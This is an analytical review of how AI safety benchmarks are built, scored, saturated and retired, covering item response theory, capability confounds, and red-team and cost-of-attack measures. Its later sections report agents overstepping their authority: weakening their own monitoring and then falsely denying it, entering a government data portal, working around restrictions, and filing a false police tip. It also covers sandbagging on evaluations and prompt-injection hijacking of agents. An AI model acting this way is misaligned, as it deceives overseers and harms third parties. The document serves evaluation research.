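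*EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, offers some evidence that wording alone can trigger a refusal. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, although the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles written in a formal style but accepted some written in prose. A ranking that counted refusals as wrong answers would place both models far too low. On a safety benchmark, where a refusal usually counts as a success, a filter this sensitive would improve the score.

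Golchin and Wetter also argue that real attackers rarely use such blunt language. This is plausible for skilled attackers, but their study measured the wording of the benchmarks, not of real attacks. Some people probably do ask bluntly, and a model should refuse them too. A low failure rate on AdvBench is evidence that it does, but little evidence of how it would respond to someone who words a request more carefully.

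Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data services to AI developers and could gain if customers decided that free public datasets were inadequate. An independent replication would therefore be useful, especially one with a different model as rewriter and judge. Labelbox's interest isn't a reason to dismiss the findings, since anyone can download AdvBench and count the duplicates, and the paper includes the instructions needed to repeat the experiment.

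### Effects on rankings and on levels

The evidence that selecting items can change a ranking is strongest when one model does the filtering, although most of it comes from old models and language tests. The HarmBench reversal between GPT-4o and Claude is strong evidence that rewording items can change the ranking too, but it comes from a single experiment with one rewriter. Using several development models to choose stronger attacks greatly raised the failure rates but left the ranking mostly intact. A shop could reasonably use a set of attacks chosen this way to choose between two agents with very different scores, but not to estimate how often either would fail with real customers.

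None of these experiments shows whether AdvBench's duplicates change rankings. If every model handles the repeated requests about as well as the other requests, removing the duplicates would only widen the intervals. But if one model does especially badly on a request that appears in 20 versions, the duplicates could lower it several places in the ranking. Researchers who have each model's result on every item could find out by counting each group of duplicates once and ranking the models again.

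## Psychometric analyses of safety scores

Researchers can also use each model's result on every item to check whether the items measure one attribute or several, and whether equally safe models do equally well on each item. Psychologists developed these methods to test people, and in 2026 several groups applied them to safety benchmarks.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

An attack success rate gives every item the same weight. Item response theory instead estimates the properties of the models and the items together. In its most common version, each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance that the model passes the item is

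P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

On a safety benchmark, "ability" means the tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards. An item's difficulty is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and its discrimination is how steeply that chance rises around that point as ability increases. The scale is arbitrary, and researchers usually set it so that the average model is near 0 and most models are between −2 and 2.

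Suppose the kettle request has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. An agent with an ability of 0 passes with a probability of 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. An agent at 1 passes 50% of the time and an agent at 2 passes 88%. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the three probabilities would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of the agent's ability.

Nobody observes these quantities directly, so a program estimates them by finding the values that best fit the recorded passes and failures. A simpler version of the theory gives every item the same discrimination, and a more flexible one adds a minimum chance of passing to allow for lucky guesses.

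A single ability, θ, may not be enough to describe an agent's safety. Suppose one agent refuses every improper refund but gives out customers' addresses, and another does the opposite. A single θ can't capture this difference, so researchers can give each agent one ability for refunds and another for privacy. Because extra abilities always help a formula fit the data used to estimate them, researchers hold back some of the responses and check which version predicts them better.

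Differential item functioning is a difference in performance on one item between groups matched on ability. If agents from two companies have the same estimated ability but one company's agents pass an item 90% of the time and the other's 50%, something besides that ability affects the result. A difference between the companies' average scores does not by itself show differential item functioning, since one company's agents may be safer.

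### How HarmBench's makers chose its items

The most detailed of these analyses concerns HarmBench, which several of the studies above used. To build it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then used the summary, rather than recorded attacks, as a guide for writing requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, such as asking for an encryption program.

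The 400 text items come in three forms. The 200 standard items are self-contained requests modelled on AdvBench and another existing set. The 100 contextual items pair a request with a passage it refers to, which makes them harder to answer with a search engine. The 100 copyright items ask for the text of books or song lyrics. Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the items into seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation, of which only copyright has its own form.

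Mazeika and colleagues scored the copyright items differently from the rest. On other items, they counted a clear attempt to help as a failure even if the resulting code wouldn't run, to keep a model's competence from affecting its safety score. On copyright items, a model failed only if it reproduced the protected text. The largest models failed these items more often, and the researchers suspected that smaller models couldn't recite the text.

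### The audit of HELM Safety's results

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain models' results in HELM Safety, which includes HarmBench. They had complete results for 81 models. On three of the four relevant datasets (the Anthropic attacks from 2022, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest), the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94, so almost every model passed almost every item. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67 and 398 usable items, varied enough to analyse.

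A saturated dataset can still contain some information. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on 1,000 of the Anthropic attacks. Their ability estimates placed a model that scored 0.957 almost five units below one that scored 0.999. The first model failed 43 times and the second failed once, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. But the logistic formula stretches the scale near a perfect score, and a judge that was wrong a few percent of the time could account for many of the 43 failures. Reading those conversations would be more useful than knowing the size of the gap in ability units.

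For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them. They measured the error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the prediction gave to the actual result. The best version with a single ability had a log-loss of 0.322. A version with separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright items had a log-loss of 0.258 and did better in all five random splits of the data. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the actual result rose from 72% to 77%.

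That is good evidence against a single ability, but it doesn't show how many there are, because seven abilities, one for each topic, predicted about as well as three (0.255). Stewart and colleagues conclude that the HarmBench score doesn't isolate one attribute. This matters more to someone who takes a higher score to mean a stronger general tendency to refuse than to someone who treats HarmBench as a checklist.

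### How much depends on the copyright items

Most of the evidence for several abilities rather than one comes from the copyright items. Estimated abilities on standard and contextual items correlate at 0.785, while ability on copyright items correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, using two abilities instead of one reduced log-loss by only 0.015, from 0.293 to 0.278. With the copyright items included, extra abilities had reduced it by 0.064, although the two comparisons used different one-ability formulas.

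The formula with two abilities still did better in all five divisions, so the remaining difference is probably real, but 0.015 may overstate it. On the full set, the one-ability formula in this comparison had a log-loss of 0.470, while a simpler special case of it reached 0.330. A more flexible formula should rarely do so much worse, so the program may have failed to find good values for its parameters. The audit doesn't report how the best one-ability formula performs without the copyright items.

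Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright items differ from the others because reciting a text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. This fits what Mazeika and colleagues saw in the largest models. However, HELM Safety scores every item with two language-model judges instead of the original text-matching program, so the audit applies only to HELM's version of the scores. An organisation that isn't concerned about models reciting song lyrics could leave out the copyright items and treat the other 298 as roughly one scale.

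### Items on which two developers' models differ

Stewart and colleagues then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and checked, within each band, whether one company's models passed an item more often. To set a cutoff for these differences, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no difference between the companies and recorded the largest difference in each set. They counted an observed difference only if it was larger than 95% of those recorded values.

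With models matched on the overall HarmBench score, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the cutoff by one method and 17 by a second. With models matched separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one item exceeded it by the first method and two by the second. With models matched by topic, the counts were two and five, and most of these items were about cybercrime.

Combining different abilities in one score can produce this pattern. Suppose two companies' agents each pass 70% of all items, but the first company's agents pass 90% of the refund items and 50% of the privacy items, while the second company's do the reverse. Every refund item will seem to favour the first company, even though nothing is wrong with the items. If researchers match the agents on refund items alone, the apparent unfairness disappears because the agents being compared are equally good at refusing refunds.

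But that matching can also hide a real difference between the companies, and Stewart and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their data. They estimated the narrower abilities from the same items they were testing. They had only 32 models, many of which share training methods, so the result is a reason to look more closely at the 13 items but doesn't show that either company's models are safer.

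### Eight benchmarks together

Whereas Stewart and colleagues studied one benchmark, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, half of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared eight. Fonseca Rivera's team used 5,255 items and up to 192 models. They estimated one ability score for each model on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

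| Factor | Benchmarks | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Phrase matching |

The first factor is the easiest to interpret. Models score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench when they refuse harmful requests, and the abilities measured by the two benchmarks correlate at 0.89. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two are between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse more harmful requests therefore tend to refuse more harmless ones too. An average of all eight scores hides this trade-off, and a developer could raise a model's average by making the model refuse more of everything.

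The other two factors are harder to interpret. AdvBench is a list of blunt requests with no context, yet it falls under "contextual harm". Do-Not-Answer tests refusals but falls under truthfulness. In the table, the three factors also correspond to three kinds of judge, so some of the correlations may come from how the benchmarks score responses. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that their names for the factors only summarise the pattern. Their checks firmly support at least two factors, and a third adds only a little.

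In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that tests with the same format or scoring method sometimes correlated more strongly than tests of the same concept, which suggests that the choice of judge may affect safety scores. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. The researchers assigned these labels themselves, so the weak correlations may partly be because the benchmarks' makers meant to measure different things.

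The audit and the eight-benchmark study are reasonably consistent, even though one rejects a single ability for HarmBench and the other assumes it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, 196 of them standard, so they had apparently left out the copyright items. Without those items, Stewart and colleagues found that one ability did nearly as well as two. Most of HarmBench therefore seems to measure something fairly uniform, and OR-Bench-Hard suggests that this is partly a general readiness to refuse. HarmBench alone can't show this because it contains no harmless requests.

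### Short tests that reproduce long ones

Once researchers know the items' difficulty and discrimination, they can choose the most informative ones. The information an item gives about an agent is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the agent's probability of passing it. For an agent with an ability of 1, the sharper kettle item gives 4 × 0.25 = 1, while the item with a discrimination of 0.5 gives 0.0625. For an agent with an ability of 3, which passes the sharper item 98% of the time, that item gives only 0.07. An adaptive test picks the most informative item at the current estimate of ability, records the result, updates the estimate and repeats.

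Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten adaptively chosen items, with 18% to 34% less error than from ten random items. Their rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. Spagliardi and colleagues cut the number of items by at least 80% wherever they could keep a correlation above 0.90.

Part of the saving comes from the items being repetitive. A fixed test of 25 chosen items ranked models on refusal strictness with a correlation of 0.94, but 25 random items gave 0.90. With 50 items, random choice did at least as well as adaptive choice on five of the eight benchmarks.

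A short test that closely reproduces a long one also reproduces its faults. If HarmBench rewards models for reacting to alarming words, ten well-chosen HarmBench items will too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found an even clearer example among the seven combined scores they tried. The easiest to reproduce from 25 items (correlation 0.96) joined HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with OR-Bench-Hard scored in reverse, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score. With OR-Bench-Hard scored normally, the correlation fell to 0.79. The reverse-scored version measures strictness coherently, but a shop that used it to choose an agent could end up with the one that turns away the most honest customers.

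Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a score does not replace evidence from real use. They recommend short tests for frequent checks during development, when a team mainly wants to know whether something has changed.

### Checking for models that behave differently in tests

The same estimates can expose some forms of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They gave some models this instruction for every HarmBench item, and others only for their weakest type of harm or when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for unlikely patterns, such as a model passing hard items but failing easy ones.

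With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of the runs in which models were cautious only about their weakest type of harm and 97% of the runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout, because such models look like ordinary strict ones. Comparing 40 new responses with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of these runs.

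A 10% false alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. If 10 of 1,000 models sandbag, the check would flag about nine of them along with 99 of the other 990, so only about one in 12 flagged models would be sandbagging. Comparison with an earlier estimate also fails if the model was already sandbagging at the time of that estimate. The study tested models that followed an instruction, and its results may not apply to models trained to avoid detection.

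The researchers could also detect when a provider had changed a model but kept its name. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, when the researchers expected about 2%. A team that reruns a benchmark after a few months may therefore be testing a different model without knowing it.

### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score may also reflect how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. They concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability, which would let a company present an improvement in capability as progress on safety. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

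| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Answering correctly about social groups | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.28 to −0.43 |
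| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. Someone who wants true answers benefits from a more knowledgeable model, even if it is no more honest. The correlation also doesn't show what caused the scores, since companies that can afford to train large models may also spend more on safety training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good.

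Later studies partly support their result. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. That matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new models. However, *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models as agents, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a general quality rating.

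*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely a safety score tracks general capability can depend on the scoring rule, even on one benchmark. R-Judge asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, its main score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model labelled correctly correlated with MMLU at only 0.16, although that correlation had been 0.85 for the first nine models. Another weakness of the main score is that a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with usable results.

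Low capability can also make a model look safe. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score of 18 models. The score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a failed attempt, so part of that result may be incompetence. But incompetence can't fully explain AgentHarm scores, because they still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks across 19 models after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97).

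Comparing versions of the same model before and after safety training would remove much of the effect of capability on safety scores. Ren and colleagues doubt that a convention of making this comparison would last, because researchers have dropped similar conventions before, and they would prefer benchmarks whose scores don't rise with capability.

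## How benchmarks age and which failures in use they missed

A psychometric analysis describes a benchmark as it was when researchers ran the models. The test items then stay the same while models improve, developers train on similar material and people use the models in new ways, so a score can lose its meaning.

### How quickly benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and measured saturation by comparing the best model on each with the fifth best. If R is the gap between their scores divided by its standard error, the saturation index is

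exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the two models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap becomes large compared with the noise. For a score s on a test of n items, Akhtar and colleagues estimate the variance as s(1 − s)/√n. They add the variances of the two scores and take the square root to get the standard error of the gap. They divide by √n instead of the usual n because benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated.

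On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the standard error is

√[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / 22.4] = 0.034.

R is then 0.01/0.034, or about 0.3, and the index is 0.92, in the highest of the study's five classes. With n in place of √n, the index would be 0.14, in the second-lowest class. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same class, but the order of the benchmarks remained similar (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

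The study counted 29 of the 60 benchmarks as saturated, meaning they had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old. That difference could be chance, but when the researchers analysed all the properties together, age and the number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Tests with more items were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which shrinks as the number of items grows. Benchmarks put together by experts were also less saturated than others of similar age.

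Hiding the test data made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the benchmarks had private data. Even if none of the four had been saturated, chance alone would produce that result about 7% of the time at the overall saturation rate. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit from keeping test data private.

Few of the 60 benchmarks concern safety. The index applies only to ranking models, so it can't show whether a safety check is still worth running. It also can't detect when a test separates models for the wrong reason, as happened with TruthfulQA.

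### TruthfulQA from 2021 to 2026

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people would answer falsely because of a popular misconception. They first tested questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They used that experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model.

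The paper reports average truth scores, from 0 to 1, for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones. The scores on the filtered questions can be calculated from those two.

| Model | All questions | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, largest version | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3, second-largest version | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J, from another developer | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

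The largest GPT-3 looks clearly less truthful than GPT-J on the full set, but the two are almost level on the unfiltered questions. The filter also affected the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-3 did worse than the next largest on the full set but slightly better on the unfiltered questions. The broader trend still holds on the unfiltered questions, where the smallest models in both families scored well above the largest.

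To check whether odd wording could explain the errors, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these versions, which is good evidence that misconceptions caused many of the original errors. They also warned that a high score wouldn't show that a model was truthful in a specialised field or in a long conversation.

TruthfulQA soon became a standard test, which gave developers reasons to improve their models' scores on it and made its questions more likely to end up in training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, replaced the tests on its leaderboard in 2024 and named TruthfulQA as one of two that showed particular signs of this contamination. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that some scores had stopped reflecting general performance.

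The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA had a separate problem. Several wrong answers to a question were often paraphrases of one another, so a model could avoid them without knowing the facts. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2025), calculated that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden.

The benchmark's makers responded with a version that offers one true answer and one false one. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) argues that past results are probably valid, because models performed similarly on the two versions. It adds that nearly all models scored higher with two options, whereas a model that exploited the extra options should have scored higher with more. That second argument is weak, because guessing gives 50% with two options and only about 20% with five or six. The similar performance is better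 evidence.

The new version had shortcuts too. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. Without the questions, it labelled answers as true or false with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The number of negative words contributed most. The paper also cites another team whose language model, after training on that task, reached 83% from the answers alone.

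Neither result proves that ordinary models take these shortcuts. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the honest answer to a question about a superstition is often a plain "no" or "nothing happens". They released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, and their classifier does barely better than chance on this set. The cleaning removed 40% of the pairs and may have left too few questions whose true answer is negative.

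Akhtar and colleagues give TruthfulQA a saturation index of 0.55, so by their measure it isn't saturated. The leading models still get different scores on it, but those scores may reflect a mix of truthfulness, general knowledge, familiarity with the questions and sensitivity to negative words. A team that kept using TruthfulQA until it was saturated would therefore have used it for too long.

### SWE-bench Verified

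SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability rather than safety, but its decline is unusually well documented. Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from reported faults in open-source software. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. Some of the original tasks were impossible to complete, so OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks and published 500 of them as the Verified set in 2024.

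OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The company audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. In one case, the tests checked three separate fixes although the task described only one, and models often made that fix but were still marked wrong.

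Together, the two percentages mean that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. If the faulty tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most about 84%. The best model already scored close to that. A score above it could mean that a model had memorized the original fix, including the parts that the task left out. Akhtar and colleagues add that OpenAI found scores increasingly reflected whether a model had been trained on the software projects.

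The 2024 screening evidently missed these faults, which mattered less while models failed most tasks for other reasons. As models solved the sound tasks, the faulty ones made up more of those they still failed. A safety team that builds a test by keeping the tasks that models fail should probably check those tasks for faults before making the test harder.

### When new attacks replace the old ones

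Benchmarks can also miss a failure because the known attacks they include are too easy to resist. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its term for prompt injection against a model that can act, for example by sending email. The institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public benchmark that includes ready-made attacks. The strongest of these succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it.

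A buyer who saw only the 11% would have thought the agent far safer than it was. But the exercise doesn't prove that the agent's developer had overfitted to the old attacks. Those attacks may have been weaker, because AgentDojo's were older than this version of the model, while the red teamers could adapt theirs to it. To establish overfitting, a researcher would need to test an earlier and a later model on both known attacks and equally strong new ones. If the failure rate fell from 40% to 5% on the known attacks but only from 40% to 35% on the new ones, training on known attacks would be a likely explanation.

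The closest evidence of that kind is the contrast between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which had similar blackmail scores but behaved differently in unfamiliar situations. The hijacking exercise shows only that the benchmark's result was a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, but that is still enough to change a purchasing decision.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

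Sycophancy was already a known risk. Perez and colleagues had published test questions for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged it. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. The immediate fault was therefore in the release process, and another benchmark would not have corrected it unless OpenAI had also considered the result in its decision.

An existing benchmark might not have caught the problem either, since a model could pass the biography questions from 2022 and still praise a terrible business plan. The testers' vague unease was more informative than the scores, but OpenAI overruled it, partly because it had no measurement of the problem. The company later said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and could block a release over a behavioural concern even when the scores were good.

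### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents did things nobody had authorised. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 such cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In June, an OpenAI agent also got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports that the Australian government learned of it only in September.

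ABC News describes two later cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's monitoring of them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, had already tested for this kind of behaviour in 2024. It gave models a goal and let them discover that they could switch off a monitor that stood in the way. But those tests gave the models a reason to resist oversight, whereas the OpenAI cases began with ordinary work, so a model could pass the tests and still misread how much an instruction allows.

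*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases, some of which arose from testing, in which Claude acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its good score in the blackmail scenario did not predict this behaviour.

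Whether a test had covered these risks depends on how broadly one describes them. Developers had long tested whether agents exceed their authority, but probably no one had written an item about false tips to the police. The remedy depends on whether a relevant test exists. If no test covers a kind of failure, someone has to define it and write items for it. If a test exists but gives the wrong answer, adding similar items will only make that wrong answer more precise.

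The monitoring cases seem to belong mainly to the second group. A better test would give agents ordinary tasks with ambiguous permissions and vary how clearly the instructions forbid the harmful step. Anthropic first responded by suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations, which should prevent similar accidents there but doesn't measure whether its models have become more careful.

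The number of disclosed cases is also a poor measure of which company's agents are safer. Outsiders don't know how many tasks the agents completed or how thoroughly each company searched its records, and a more thorough search will find more incidents.

### What the evidence says about the remedies

The best-known remedy is to keep the items private, but the saturation study is a poor test of whether this works. Models can saturate a private benchmark by improving, and the presence of public items in training data can inflate scores without saturating the benchmark. A more direct test would compare each model's scores on private items and on public items of the same difficulty. A model that did much better on the public items would probably have learned some of them.

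Replacing test items on a schedule makes old leaks less useful, and new contests are one source of fresh attacks. But a regularly updated test may still fail to separate models. LiveBench, a test of general ability, is updated regularly, yet it had an index of 0.99 in the saturation study, with the top five models scoring around 79% and within 1.1 points of each other. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models have similar scores that are well short of perfect. New items of the same difficulty would probably not separate them.

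Changing a benchmark's tests can also reorder its ranking. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places when Hugging Face changed its tests. Some may have fallen because their training data included the old questions. But the new tests also covered different skills, so how far a model moved doesn't show how much it had gained from contamination.

A third proposal is to publish conditions for retirement. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven grounds:

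- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, such as very uneven numbers of each correct answer
- many labelling errors
- a task that no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes in what words or labels mean

They recommend assessing a benchmark regularly, then reporting the reasons and alternatives, and finally posting a notice wherever people find it. Its makers could retire only the faulty part.

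TruthfulQA and SWE-bench Verified would each have met at least two of these conditions. But San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, so reasonable people could apply the list to the same benchmark and disagree. They also point out that companies have little reason to retire a test on which their models do well. They therefore want outside bodies, such as the European Union's AI Office, to be able to retire benchmarks too, and would let the makers appeal. Nobody has yet shown that published criteria lead to earlier retirement or better decisions. But publishing them takes little effort, and a maker who sets a threshold before seeing the scores will find it harder to move later.

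A developer retiring a safety benchmark could stop using its items to compare models but keep them as regression tests. This would suit many of the recorded attacks that current models resist.

### Measuring what an attack costs

A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the amount an attacker must spend to break a model has no upper limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reported estimates of this cost for four models in July 2026. Finding an attack that worked reliably across all the tested domains cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for the cyber domain alone, and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no attack that worked reliably across all the domains for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

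Such figures can come from a simple calculation. If each candidate attack costs 50 cents to try and one in 1,000 works, an attacker should expect to spend about $500 to find one that works. If 30,000 candidates all fail, the tester has spent $15,000 but can't claim that a successful attack would cost that much. By the rule of three, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one candidate in 10,000 works, which puts the expected cost above $5,000.

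This measure also has a ceiling, set by the tester's budget. FAR.AI couldn't tell which of the two strongest models it tested was harder to break. Its estimates also assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many attacks that worked across a domain. Cheaper computing could also lower the cost of breaking a model from one year to the next, even if the model didn't change. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests measuring the computation an attack requires, which would remove the effect of changing prices.

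The effort needed to find a failure is a good measure against a deliberate attacker who gives up if the search becomes too hard. It is much less useful for sycophancy or for an agent that exceeds its instructions, because nobody is trying to cause those failures.

### Linking an old version to a new one

Suppose the shop replaces its refund benchmark every year. Its old agent scored 80% on last year's version, and its new agent scores 75% on this year's. The new agent may be worse, or the new questions may be harder. Test makers in education solve this problem by repeating some questions, called anchor items, in both versions.

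Item response theory gives one way to use anchor items. Assume for simplicity that all items have the same discrimination, and that the shop sets each year's scale so that the average agent tested that year has an ability of 0. The anchor items had an average difficulty of 0.4 last year and −0.1 this year. If the items haven't changed, this year's average agent must be better by 0.5, so the shop adds 0.5 to every ability on the new scale. An agent with an ability of 0.8 this year is at 1.3 on last year's scale. It has therefore improved on a predecessor that scored 1.0 last year, although its unadjusted score is lower.

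The method depends on the anchors staying equally hard for agents of the same ability. If developers have trained on them, the anchors will look easier than they should. Suppose this lowers their estimated average difficulty to −0.6. The shop would then add 1.0 instead of 0.5 and credit every new agent with progress it hadn't made. It can drop anchors whose difficulty has changed much more than the others', but this won't help if all the anchors have leaked. The anchors should also cover the same range of topics as the full test, and the same judge should score both versions.

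Recorded attacks make especially poor anchors because developers are supposed to repair known failures. An attack that worked last year may fail this year because of a narrow repair, so its failure is little evidence about whether other attacks still work. Ordinary harmful requests and ambiguous instructions are probably more stable if they are kept private.

For attacks, the shop could instead hold a model constant by including the same open-weight model in every contest. Changes in that model's failure rate would show how much the attackers and scenarios have changed. If it fails in 5% of attempts one year and 10% the next, a new agent that still fails in 5% has probably resisted attacks better than its unchanged rate suggests. The comparison is only approximate, because attackers may learn the old model's weaknesses or lose interest in it.
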